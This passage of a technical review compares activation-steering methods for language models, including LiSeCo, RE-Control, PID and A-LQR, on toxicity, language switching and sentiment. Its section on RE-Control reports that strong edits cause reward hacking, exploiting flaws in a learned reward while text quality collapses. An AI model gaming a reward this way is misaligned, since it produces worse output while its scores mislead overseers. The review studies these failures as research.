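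The main baseline was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for one language from the average for another and adds the result at a single layer. This is a stronger baseline than a vector built from two words. Michaelov and colleagues used the same 997 translated sentences to train the LiSeCo probes and compute the average differences. They first explored settings on Llama 3.2 1B, then compared the methods on 1,512 new stories for each pair of languages.

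LiSeCo scored higher than difference-in-means on five of the eight models: BLOOM, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Tiny Aya. There was no clear difference on Qwen 3, and difference-in-means was better on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. LiSeCo also needed less tuning. It scored higher on the same five models when it used a single setting for all models, editing every layer with a bound of 10⁻⁸, even though Michaelov and colleagues had chosen the best layer for difference-in-means separately for each model.

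The comparison puts difference-in-means at some disadvantage. Michaelov and colleagues fixed its strength at 1 for every model because that had worked best on one small Llama model. Choosing a strength for each model might have narrowed the gap.

A bound of 10⁻⁸ is also hard to interpret as a probability, since nobody who asks for Spanish means that one English sentence in a hundred million is acceptable. On the probe's internal scale, before the sigmoid, a limit of 0.005 corresponds to −5.3 and one of 10⁻⁸ to −18.4, which is about three and a half times as far from zero, where the probe gives both classes equal probability. The bound effectively sets the strength of the push, much like the multiplier of a steering vector. Michaelov and colleagues tried no value lower than 10⁻⁸, so an even stricter bound might have worked better.

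The results behind the averages differ widely between languages. LiSeCo could steer all eight models into English, but on EuroLLM the only other switch that worked was from English to Spanish. Gemma 3 showed a milder version of the same pattern. For switching into Hindi, difference-in-means did better than LiSeCo on Qwen 3 but worse on the Llama models.

Michaelov and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the direction along which a probe accurately separates two languages may not control which one the model writes. Second, a two-class probe divides the whole activation space between two languages, so the activations for every other language must fall on one side or the other. English may be easier to separate from other languages because it is usually the main language in training and may take up more of the space. The second explanation also fits the behaviour of Gemma 2, which drifted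 into Portuguese and French when Cheng and Amo Alonso steered it towards Spanish.

Gemma had the weakest results in one study and was among the two weakest models in the other, although the studies used different generations of it. Both versions are small, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, but LiSeCo worked well on a Llama model with 3 billion, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the weak results. Users should probably test each model family before relying on results from another.

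The two studies also disagree about whether to edit the early layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso advise against it because it raises perplexity, while Michaelov and colleagues got their best results on Llama 3.2 1B by editing all or most layers. The difference in models could explain this, as could the scoring, because a perplexity threshold doesn't penalise text that becomes somewhat less natural but stays below it.

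### Extreme targets and modest changes in the text

The edits in the RAPTOR tests always reached their targets, but the judge, a language model, found only a modest rise in the intended sentiment of the text. Gao and colleagues ran the same test with directions from Gaussian Concept Subspace, an earlier method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions rather than a single one, and used the same rule to set the strength of the edits. The judge rated the sentiment 1.74 out of 10 without steering, 2.14 with Gaussian Concept Subspace and 2.88 with RAPTOR. RAPTOR's gain over the unedited text was nearly three times as large as the other method's, so the choice of direction made a substantial difference. The texts from the two methods were almost equally natural, at 7.93 for RAPTOR and 7.89 for Gaussian Concept Subspace.

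The judge also rated how well the steering had succeeded overall. RAPTOR scored 6.05, only slightly above the 5.61 for unedited text. The averages cover only the 160 of 300 combinations of prompt and random seed that produced valid text under every condition. If large edits sometimes ruined the output, excluding those cases would make the method's text look more natural than it typically is.

Some of the sample outputs missed the target completely. In one test, which steered the model towards hate speech, the unedited text was a sentence about social media spreading misinformation. The steered text was "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society", which is the opposite of hate speech. In another test, which steered away from truth, a correct statement about the Eiffel Tower became the claim that it "stands 330 feet taller when Paris isn't humid", which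 is at least false, as intended.

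## How far to push: reward gained against the size of the change

Pushing an activation further usually changes the text more, in both wanted and unwanted ways. To manage this trade-off, RE-Control's stated objective penalizes the size of the change, while LiSeCo puts a hard bound on the score. Cheng and Amo Alonso also describe a "naturalness-first" variant, which limits the size of the edit and lowers the score as far as that limit allows. They derive its solution but leave testing it to future work.

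### Same direction, different lengths

The penalty, the budget and the bound are easiest to compare when the score is linear. Let w · h measure toxicity, so that lower is better, and let the value function be V(h) = −w · h. For one activation, the three problems are

Penalty: maximise −w · (h + u) − λ‖u‖²

Budget: minimise ν(w · (h + u)) subject to ‖u‖² ≤ β

Bound: minimise ‖u‖² subject to ν(w · (h + u)) ≤ α

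As in the derivation of LiSeCo's formula, any part of u perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score. The best edit therefore points along −w in all three problems, and only its length ℓ differs. This edit lowers w · h by ℓ‖w‖.

With a penalty, the best length maximises ℓ‖w‖ − λℓ². The slope, ‖w‖ − 2λℓ, is zero at ℓ = ‖w‖/(2λ). With a budget, the score keeps falling as ℓ grows, so the best edit uses the whole budget. With a bound, the edit has to close the gap g = w · h − ν⁻¹(α) and should go no further.

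| | Length of the edit | What the user fixes | What varies between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | ‖w‖/(2λ) | the exchange rate between score and size | the final score |
| Budget | √β | the size | the final score |
| Bound | g/‖w‖, or 0 if g is negative | the highest score allowed | the size |

For a single activation, the choice between them is only a choice of units, because the right λ or β will reproduce any edit that the bound requires. They differ when one setting has to serve many activations. The penalty gives the same edit as the bound only if

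λ = ‖w‖²/(2g)

and g changes from one activation to the next. An activation with twice the gap needs half the λ, and one that already satisfies the bound needs an infinite λ. No single λ can therefore reproduce the bound everywhere, and neither can a single β.

The formulas also show that, with a linear score, the penalty and the budget each add a fixed vector to every activation, which is the approach both methods were meant to improve on. Cheng and Amo Alonso partly recognise this when they note that Inference-Time Intervention had already approximated the budget solution by searching over settings. RE-Control avoids adding a fixed vector only because its value function is nonlinear.

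### The sign of the budget solution

Cheng and Amo Alonso give the solution to the budget problem as u = √β w/‖w‖, which has the wrong sign. Their proof replaces minimising ν(w · (h + u)) with maximising w · u. That would be correct if ν were decreasing, or if w pointed away from toxicity, as it did in the 2024 version of LiSeCo. In the revised paper, the sigmoid is increasing and w points towards toxicity, so the solution should be

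u = −√β w/‖w‖

The error is large. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), an edit of length 0.84 along −w lowers the score of (0.4, 0.2) from 0.88 to 0.10, whereas the published formula would raise it to 0.998. LiSeCo uses the bound, so the error doesn't affect its edits or test results.

### Both methods on the same activations

The same example, with its ceiling of 0.1, also shows how RE-Control's updates behave. If the value function is V(h) = −w · h, its gradient is −w everywhere and has length 5. Thirty updates with a step size of 0.005 therefore produce an edit of length 30 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.75.

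Kong and colleagues argue that a limited number of small updates can replace the penalty. They are right when V is linear, because n updates of size α then give the same edit as a penalty with λ = 1/(2αn), which is 3.33 here. The step size of 0.005 is chosen to give an edit about as long as LiSeCo's. Their published setting for Vicuna on HH-RLHF, thirty updates of 0.5, would give an edit of length 75 on this V.

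Each cell in the last three columns gives the length of the edit, followed by the score after it:

| Activation | Score before | LiSeCo | 30 updates, linear V | 104 updates, curved V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.10 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.05 | 0 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.001 | 0.10 / 0.03 |
| (1, 1) | 0.999 | 1.84 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.96 | 1.70 / 0.18 |

With the linear V, the updates leave (0.4, 0.2) slightly above the ceiling and hardly help (1, 1). They also lower the score of (−1, 0) from 0.05 to 0.001, although it was already acceptable. Changing the number of updates doesn't solve this, because it takes 34 updates to bring (0.4, 0.2) under the ceiling and 74 for (1, 1), by which point the score of (−1, 0) is about 0.000005.

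A uniform push can improve an average with a smaller total squared length, but unlike a bound, it doesn't ensure that every activation stays within a limit. LiSeCo's three edits have a total squared length of 4.09. Three equal edits of length 0.89 would lower w · h by the same amount on average, with a total of only 2.39, but they would leave w · h at 0.93 for the activation (1, 1).

### A value function that levels off

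The last column of the table uses a curved value function,

V(h) = ln(1 − σ(w · h))

where σ is the sigmoid. This is the logarithm of the probe's probability that the text is harmless. Its gradient is −σ(w · h)w, so the push has nearly full strength when the score is close to 1 and fades as the score approaches 0.

With the same step size, 104 updates bring (0.4, 0.2) down to the ceiling. They move (1, 1) almost as far as LiSeCo does and barely change (−1, 0). A value function that levels off where the text is already good can therefore have much of the effect of a bound without anyone setting a threshold.

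V should level off only where activations need little correction, though. If V were the probability of harmless text instead of its logarithm, the gradient would be −σ(1 − σ)w, which is close to zero when σ is near either 0 or 1. The same 104 updates would then move (1, 1), the activation most in need of correction, by less than 0.003. A reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as Kong and colleagues' example of a summary under ten words, could cause this problem because its exact value function is a probability.

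RE-Control's training doesn't ensure that V levels off where the text is good enough. The training data include only unedited activations, so V's shape at edited ones depends on how the network extrapolates.

### What happened when RE-Control pushed harder

Kong and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates for Vicuna-7B on 1,000 random HH-RLHF prompts. As the step size grew, the average reward first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the edit being computed inaccurately when steps are large. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and then rose again. Under strong edits, diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero, so the responses consisted largely of repetition and had little to do with the prompts. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence of overoptimisation.

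The process can go wrong at two points, because V only estimates the reward, which itself only estimates quality. If the reward falls while the updates continue to raise V, then V has stopped predicting the reward. If the reward rises while the text gets worse, the reward model is giving high scores to bad text. The second rise in reward could be an example, although Kong and colleagues explain it as an escape from one local minimum towards another. Their explanation seems incomplete. The updates raise V, so they would approach maxima rather than minima. The curve also averages over a thousand prompts, with separate updates at every token, so a single pair of peaks in V would produce its shape only if most activations reached them after a similar number of updates.

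Kong and colleagues chose their settings by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence, which was enough to protect against a collapse of the text here. Diversity and coherence add up to 1.38 for unedited Vicuna, and the reward gain at the chosen settings was only 0.32, far too small to outweigh such a collapse. If the reward model's scores had varied by tens of points, the gain could have outweighed it.

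The clearest evidence that RE-Control can push too far comes from GPT-4's judgements, because GPT-4 was not used to choose the edits. Kong and colleagues plotted the win rate against running time as they increased the number of updates. It rose at first but eventually declined, which they attribute to reward hacking, where the edits exploit flaws in the learned reward.

The same test compared RE-Control with controlled decoding, varying how many candidate tokens controlled decoding considered. When both ran for about 155 minutes, RE-Control had a win rate of 75% and controlled decoding 62%, even though RE-Control processed prompts one at a time rather than in batches.

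The number of updates in RE-Control sets both its running time and the strength of its edits. Running more updates without reducing the step size therefore strengthens the edits, which may make the answers worse. Halving the step size whenever the number of updates doubles would keep the strength roughly constant. Controlled decoding has a separate weight for strength, so it can consider more candidates without giving the reward more influence.

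### The case for each kind of limit

A supporter of reward-based steering can object that someone has to choose the threshold for a bound. In the example, each tenfold reduction in the ceiling adds just under 0.5 to the length of the edit, and the method provides no way to decide which ceiling justifies the longer edit. A bound also doesn't reward doing better than required, which is a drawback for a quality like helpfulness.

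Meeting a bound can also require a very large edit, and LiSeCo makes that edit no matter how much it damages the text. With a penalty, the edit stops growing when any further improvement in the score would be outweighed by the penalty for the added size.

A supporter of bounds can reply that the reward provides no natural stopping point. With a linear V and no penalty, every further update raises the predicted reward. RE-Control's users must still decide when to stop by choosing a step size and a number of updates, whose effects are hard to judge before seeing the resulting text. A threshold can at least be based on a policy, and users can check the probe's scores against labelled examples. Even a poorly chosen threshold leaves activations that already satisfy it unchanged, whereas too many updates can affect every token.

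Many uses involve both a quality to maximise and a limit to meet, such as making answers as helpful as possible while keeping toxicity low.

The method from Skifstad and colleagues lies between a penalty and a bound, because it penalises both the size of the edit and the distance from a target, which it scales to the usual length of activations at each layer. For a single layer with target τ and a unit vector v, a simple version would minimise

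(τ − v · (h + u))² + ρ‖u‖²

The solution is u = (τ − v · h)v/(1 + ρ), which closes the same fraction of the gap for every activation (80% when ρ = 0.25). Activations far from the target get longer edits, as they do under a bound, but the edit always stops short of the target.

Some evidence also suggests that the best strength differs between activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering fails when an edit falls short of or overshoots a "basin", a region in which the model tends to correct small disturbances. In a test of steering between English and Chinese, its method set a separate strength for each activation, up to a maximum, so that the edit would land in such a basin. This worked better than one carefully tuned strength, and the advantage was larger on tokens unlike those used for tuning. The result is evidence against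 using a single fixed length, but it doesn't show that a user's threshold would stop the edit in the right place.

### Effect and fluency in other steering methods

Two broad studies from 2026 measured how much other steering methods lower text quality in achieving their effects. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested Inference-Time Intervention, Contrastive Activation Addition and Linear-AcT on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version. One task was to make a model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in response to general prompts like "Tell a story". The other was to reduce toxicity.

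A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for how well it followed the prompt. The researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's for the concept and for fluency.

On the base models, steering that successfully added a concept also made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Much of the damage was repetition, as when one steered model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Contrastive Activation Addition offered the best compromise of the three.

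On the instruction-tuned models, steering hardly increased the presence of the concept, and the text stayed fluent. Steering had more effect when the task was to reduce toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo only on base models, so their results may not carry over to the chat models that most people use. RE-Control was tested on chat models, but it may have succeeded there partly because its reward favours helpful and harmless answers, which such models already tend to give.

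Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts more successfully than steering and with less damage, but every steering method reduced toxicity more than either of them. Steering therefore seems easier to justify for removing something than for adding it, and a bound is also most natural for removal.

Macocco and colleagues also found that perplexity did not correlate with rated fluency across their combinations of models and methods. It favoured repetition and penalised some fluent but unusual sentences. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. These results add to the doubts about the evidence that LiSeCo's text is natural, while RE-Control's diversity score is closer to the type-token ratio. But Macocco and colleagues caution that the ratio may miss subtler harm from better methods.

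In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted how well the text expressed a concept against the average of eleven side effects. These included effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

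Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No method that edits activations got the model to express the concept better than prompting did without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, steers along a learned direction and varies the strength from token to token. At its selected setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. The eleven measures of side effects worsened by an average of 11% of their ranges on the smaller model and 12% on the larger.

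These tests involved only adding concepts, so they don't contradict Macocco and colleagues' finding that steering is better at removing toxicity.

The trade-off between concept expression and fluency varied greatly between methods. In a test with English prompts on the smaller model, A-PSR gained 1.31 points in concept expression and lost 0.07 in fluency. Difference-in-means, which adds a fixed vector, gained only 0.31 and lost 0.26. A-PSR varies the strength of its edits, but it also edits every layer and learns its direction by training, so the varying strength may not be the main reason for its better result.

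Steering strengths chosen in English also worked less well in other languages. Yang and colleagues tested the same settings on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but relevance to the prompt fell more for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency fell more for 9. With the fixed vector, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

Some weak edits improved measures unrelated to the concept, and reversing the direction of the edit removed these gains or turned them into losses. Side effects therefore depend on an edit's direction as well as its size, and a small edit is not always better than a slightly larger one.

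Leaving some tokens unedited can reduce the damage from steering, but perhaps by less than perplexity suggests. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B answered general instructions, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 27.2 with a fifth of the tokens steered and 48.6 with all of them steered. Repetition followed the same pattern. But GPT-5-mini preferred the steered answer about as rarely with a fifth of the tokens steered (39.6% of the time) as with all of them steered (38.4%), where 50% would mean no preference.

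### No direct comparison

No published test appears to compare RE-Control with LiSeCo. Research on steering towards a reward uses RE-Control as a baseline. Ashrafi and colleagues do this, and *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) does it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with difference-in-means and Activation Addition. Macocco and colleagues tested neither RE-Control nor LiSeCo, and nor did Yang and colleagues.

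Yang and colleagues did test some related methods. One adds a linear probe's weight vector at a chosen strength, which raises a linear score as much as a change of that size can. Another, ODESteer, follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function over several steps, much as RE-Control does. On the smaller Gemma model with English prompts, both improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is weak evidence about RE-Control and LiSeCo themselves. Both related methods edited a single middle layer, unlike RE-Control and LiSeCo in their main tests.

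A fair comparison would measure success the same way for both methods, for example by using one toxicity classifier to label LiSeCo's training texts and to supply RE-Control's reward. It would let each method edit the layers that suit it and vary the strength of both, so that readers could compare text quality at the same level of toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso compare LiSeCo with other methods but show only the best setting for each, so readers can't tell whether a method with more natural text was better or just changed the activations less.

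## Whether a change in an internal score reaches the text

Steering can improve the score from a probe or value function without improving the text. Probes and value functions learn to predict an attribute or a reward from the unedited model's activations, and steering then uses them to choose edits. A good score after an edit means that the activation now resembles those that went with good text in training. Whether the model goes on to write good text depends on how the rest of its computation responds to the edit.

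The risk that a change in the score won't reach the text takes a different form in each method. RE-Control edits the last layer, after which almost no computation remains, while LiSeCo edits many layers, and the layers between them can alter or undo its edits.

### The next state and the edited state

Kong and colleagues start from the textbook rule of policy iteration, which picks the edit u that maximises E[V(s_{i+1})], the expected value of the next state. RE-Control's gradient steps instead increase V(s_i + u), the value of the edited activation itself.

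The two rules would agree if V satisfied the Bellman equation at edited states, because V(s_i + u) would then equal the average value of the states that follow. But V is trained only on unedited responses, so it isn't guaranteed to satisfy the equation at edited states.

An edit to the last layer can change the internal score without changing the text. Once the model has drawn a token, it discards the edited activation h_i + u_i and computes everything else from the cache and the token, so the edit can affect what follows only by changing the probabilities for the next token.

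V has no such restriction. The last-layer hidden state also contains information about the text so far, and some of that information predicts the final reward regardless of which token comes next. After several insulting sentences, V will probably be low. Its gradient may then point towards activations typical of more polite text, and moving h_i in that direction raises V without removing the insults already written.

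Suppose h has two coordinates. The first is the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens, one leading to a reward of 6 and the other to a reward of 2. The second records how polite the text has been, and each unit of it adds 1 to the final reward whichever token comes next. Near even odds, V(h) = 4 + h₁ + h₂ is a good value function. It weighs the coordinates equally, but the output layer reads only the first. Starting from h = (0, 0), four possible edits compare as follows:

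| Edit | Squared length | V after the edit | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6.00 | 4.92 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 5.00 | 4.92 |
| (1.41, 0) | 2 | 5.41 | 5.22 |

RE-Control follows the gradient, (1, 1), but dropping the second coordinate would halve the edit's squared length and produce exactly the same text. V also ranks the last two edits, (1, 1) and (1.41, 0), which have equal length, in the wrong order.

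A real model probably has no direction that leaves every token score exactly unchanged, though some directions affect the scores far less than others. Vicuna's output matrix, for example, has about 32,000 rows and only 4,096 columns. RE-Control's gains in win rate show that a useful part of its edits does reach the text, but the rise in V isn't a reliable measure of how much.

An operator could follow the textbook rule at the last layer by running the model on each likely next token, scoring the resulting states with V, and raising the probability of the tokens whose states score highest. This is close to prefix-scored decoding, which was far slower than RE-Control in the original tests. Much of RE-Control's speed therefore comes from not checking which states its edits lead to.

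The last-layer argument would not apply to edits to the cache, because the model reads the cache again at every later token. V would still have to be accurate for states that the model never produces on its own.

### LiSeCo's condition for controlling the text

In an appendix, Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a lemma about when a bound on activations becomes a bound on the text. It requires that

ν(w_ℓ · h) = a(F_ℓ(h)) for every h in the activation space

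where F_ℓ is the combined effect of all the layers after ℓ, and a is the function that scores the output for the attribute. The probe must be the same function as the attribute scorer applied to the output of the remaining layers. The proof is then short. If the two functions are identical, the activations that the probe places within the bounds are exactly those that lead to an output within the bounds, so keeping to the first set guarantees the second.

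The condition is extremely strong. The probe's score doesn't change when h moves perpendicular to w_ℓ, so in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the remaining layers would have to produce equally toxic text however far h moved in any of the 4,095 other independent directions. Cheng and Amo Alonso add that training would have to recover the function perfectly from data.

The lemma also simplifies what a language model does. The scorer a rates a whole text, but one pass through the layers gives only the probabilities for one token, and the lemma leaves out the random sampling that completes the text. The output depends on more than the activation at one position, because attention in later layers brings in information from earlier tokens.

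In practice, it would be enough for the text to comply whenever the probe's score does, and only at the activations that edits produce. But this weaker condition is still a claim about the effects of an edit, and a probe's accuracy on held-out text doesn't test it.

The condition fails in LiSeCo's results. Editing only the last layer did little to turn English into Spanish, and LiSeCo worked well only when it edited many layers. If the condition held at even one layer, editing that layer alone would be enough.

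### How later layers undo an edit

Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a later layer can reverse some or all of an edit. If w · h is 2 and the limit is −2.2, LiSeCo lowers w · h by 4.2. An attention head in the next layer might then respond to the abusive tone of a prompt and raise w · h by 3. If LiSeCo made only this one edit, most of the correction would be gone before the model produced a word.

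Imposing the bound again at every layer fixes this. The next edit removes the 3, and if the last layer is also edited, no layer remains to restore the score before the output matrix. Edits below the last layer can also influence later tokens through the cache, which RE-Control's edits cannot do.

Repeating the intervention across layers doesn't help with information that the probes miss. If a model also represents toxicity in a direction perpendicular to w, later layers can still use that direction while every score stays within bounds. The probes at different layers are also trained on the same comments and labels, so they may well make the same mistakes.

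At the last layer, LiSeCo has the same problem as RE-Control. Its edit there is cw, a multiple of w, which changes the token scores by cMw. A direction can be excellent for detecting whether the text so far is toxic or in English and still have little effect on the next word. The weak last-layer results fit this explanation.

### Values that a model represents but doesn't act on

An agent may make a bad choice because it failed to work out which action is better, or because it contains that information but doesn't use it. Luo, Aghzal and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested these two explanations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, three models from 2024 and 2025.

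The experiments used two tasks. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, the agent buys a product from a simulated website and receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches its instructions.

For every possible move in Grid, Luo and colleagues calculated the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far. For products in WebShop, they estimated the value of a click by letting the agent continue 40 times and averaging the reward. They then trained linear probes to predict which action was better from activations recorded before the agent wrote anything. The next table gives the percentage of decisions on which the probe and the agent's choice disagreed about the better action:

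| | Grid: only the probe right | Grid: only the agent right | WebShop: only the probe right | WebShop: only the agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 1.8 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5 | 0.1 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 9.5 |

Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the correct answers. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the actions, but the model may never have ranked them. However, the Grid probes also did well when an obstacle forced a detour, where heading straight for the goal gives the wrong answer. The WebShop decisions were close by design, because the candidates were products the agent was likely to click. The agent chose the better of two products only about half the time.

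The second part of the study bears more directly on LiSeCo. One of the edits in Grid was the shortest vector that changes the probe's four predicted distances by a chosen amount δ:

u = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)†δ

where the rows of W are the probe's weights for the four moves and † marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse even when an exact one doesn't exist. With a single row w, this becomes δw/‖w‖², which is LiSeCo's formula with δ as the distance to the limit. The edit should have made the agent prefer the move that the probe rated higher. In fact it had little effect on the agent's preferences at any layer.

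Luo and colleagues then lengthened the probe's edit to match the edit from a more successful method of their own. The longer edit shifted preferences at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern across the two tasks. The original edit therefore failed partly because it was too short. The shortest edit that changes a score can be too short to change a decision, which is a concern for any method that minimises the size of its edits.

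Their own method, Natural Value Transport, learns in the opposite direction. For Grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and recorded how the activations and predicted distances changed. They fitted a matrix B to predict the change in activation from the change in distances, δ, and used Bδ as the edit. This shifted preferences more consistently, mainly in late layers. Edits of the same length in random directions, or from a scrambled version of B, didn't reproduce the pattern consistently.

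A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Let the first coordinate of an activation be the value plus some unrelated noise, and let the second be the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the value exactly, so the best probe is w = (1, −1). The shortest edit that raises its score by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), but when the value itself rises by 1, the activation changes by (1, 0). If later layers use the sum of the two coordinates, the natural change raises that sum by 1, while the probe's edit doesn't change it.

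Luo and colleagues then combined the two parts, using a probe to choose the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the agent towards it. In Grid, the share of 100 test maps that the agent solved rose from 14% to 30% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and from 59% to 68% with Qwen2.5-32B. In WebShop, the average reward rose from 0.473 to 0.501 with Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 with gpt-oss-20b and from 0.358 to 0.452 with Qwen2.5-32B.

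With 100 maps, only the first of the Grid gains is clearly too large to be chance. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe, which may have contributed to the gains. These runs compare steering with no steering, so they don't show that an agent steered along the probe's own direction would have done worse.

Luo and colleagues didn't test RE-Control or LiSeCo. They measured the effect of editing one layer at a time, whereas LiSeCo repeats its edit at many layers, and RE-Control's value function is nonlinear. But both methods rely on the assumption that what predicts an outcome can also be used to change it, and these tests gave that assumption little support.

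### Correcting the error that remains

One approach from control theory accounts for how an edit affects successive layers. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a PID controller, which combines a proportional term that responds to the current error, an integral term for the sum of past errors, and a derivative term for how fast the error is changing.

Their error r(ℓ) is the average activation for desired examples at layer ℓ minus the average for undesired ones. The edit is

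u(ℓ) = K_p r(ℓ) + K_i Σ_{j<ℓ} r(j) + K_d (r(ℓ) − r(ℓ−1))

where the three K's are constants that the user sets. Common steering vectors use only the first term. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this leaves a permanent error if each layer keeps adding a disturbance.

Suppose the proportional term removes half the error at each layer and the layer then adds 1. The error settles at 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. The integral term grows until it cancels the added 1, which lets the error fall to zero. It can also overshoot, and the derivative term dampens that.

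For their toxicity tests, Nguyen and colleagues calculated the errors in sequence, with the edits at earlier layers already in place. The edit at layer 10 therefore reflects how layers 1 to 9 changed the earlier edits. But they did this in advance, using averages over training examples. When the model answers a user, each layer adds a fixed vector regardless of the current activation, so the controller gets no feedback from the text it is steering.

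In tests on 1,000 prompts, adding the integral and derivative terms modestly reduced the share of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic. On Llama-3-8B, the share was 5.80% without steering, 1.21% with Mean-AcT (the same sequential method with only the proportional term), and 0.72% with the PID version. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 4.17%, 0.68% and 0.51%.

The measured effect of steering on the text depends on the evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues report roughly eightfold reductions in toxicity according to both the classifier and a language model acting as judge, but their numbers support this only for the classifier. The judge found toxicity in 15.0% of Llama's unsteered continuations and 4.36% of the steered ones, a 3.4-fold reduction. For Gemma, the reduction was 4.6-fold.

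### Planning for the layers ahead

Skifstad and colleagues' A-LQR, which plans for later layers, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard technique from the 1960s. Unlike the PID method, it measures the activation at every layer while the model generates text.

The method starts from a linear approximation. Let δ(ℓ) be the deviation of an activation from its target at layer ℓ. Then

δ(ℓ+1) ≈ A_ℓ δ(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

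where the matrix A_ℓ, the layer's Jacobian, describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output. A-LQR chooses all the edits together to minimise

Σ_ℓ [δ(ℓ)ᵀ Q δ(ℓ) + u(ℓ)ᵀ R u(ℓ)]

plus a similar penalty on the deviation at the final layer. Q sets the cost of missing the target and R the cost of a large edit.

This problem has an exact solution, found by working backwards. A matrix S_ℓ records how costly a deviation at layer ℓ will turn out to be once the later layers have acted on it. Starting from the final penalty, each step computes

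K_ℓ = (S_{ℓ+1} + R)⁻¹ S_{ℓ+1} A_ℓ

S_ℓ = Q + A_ℓᵀ S_{ℓ+1} (A_ℓ − K_ℓ)

and the edit is u(ℓ) = −K_ℓ δ(ℓ).

If the matrices are single numbers, one layer remains, and the weights are 4 on the error and 1 on the edit, the formula gives an edit of u = −0.8aδ, where δ is the deviation and a is the factor by which the layer multiplies it. If the layer doubles the deviation, the edit is −1.6δ and leaves 0.4δ. If the layer shrinks the deviation to a tenth, the edit is only −0.08δ, because the layer already removes most of the deviation. LiSeCo makes the same edit in both cases, since it corrects the whole deviation before the next layer acts.

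At each layer, A-LQR sets a target for v · h, where v points from the average activation of undesired examples to that of desired ones. The target is the distance between that layer's two averages multiplied by a strength λ, which the user chooses. A-LQR takes the shortest edit that would reach the target and multiplies it by K_ℓ, which can change both the edit's length and its direction.

### How good the linear approximation is

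A-LQR reuses one set of Jacobians for every token, calculated around the average activations of the desired examples. To see how much a layer's Jacobian varies between inputs, Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the Jacobians' main directions of change coincide. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about a single concept. The approximation is therefore weakest there, although much of the earlier research found that steering works best in the middle layers.

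They also derive a bound on how far an activation can drift from its target. The bound grows with the errors of the linear approximation, and ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B stayed within it. One of its constants is estimated from sampled runs, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt, unlike LiSeCo's formula, which does give that guarantee for its probe score. The bound became looser with unfamiliar or adversarial prompts, although the actual errors stayed stable.

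A-LQR addresses only part of the objection to internal scores. It models how an edit reaches a later layer, but the target there is still a position along v. The objective it minimizes includes neither the next-token scores nor the finished text. Like LiSeCo's, its calculation covers one pass through the layers and starts again at each token. If v poorly predicts what the model will write, A-LQR's more efficient edits will still move the activations to the wrong position.

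### What planning achieved

Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity with 1,000 prompts, repeated five times. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, the share fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The PID method of Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.70% on Llama-3-8B but had no effect on Qwen-2.5-14B, where A-LQR reduced the share from 3.26% to 0.12%.

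The text usually became less natural. Perplexity rose from 6.74 to 8.35 on Llama-3-8B and from 8.95 to 12.26 on Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen-2.5-3B it rose from 8.96 to 22.35, and Skifstad and colleagues have no explanation for this larger increase.

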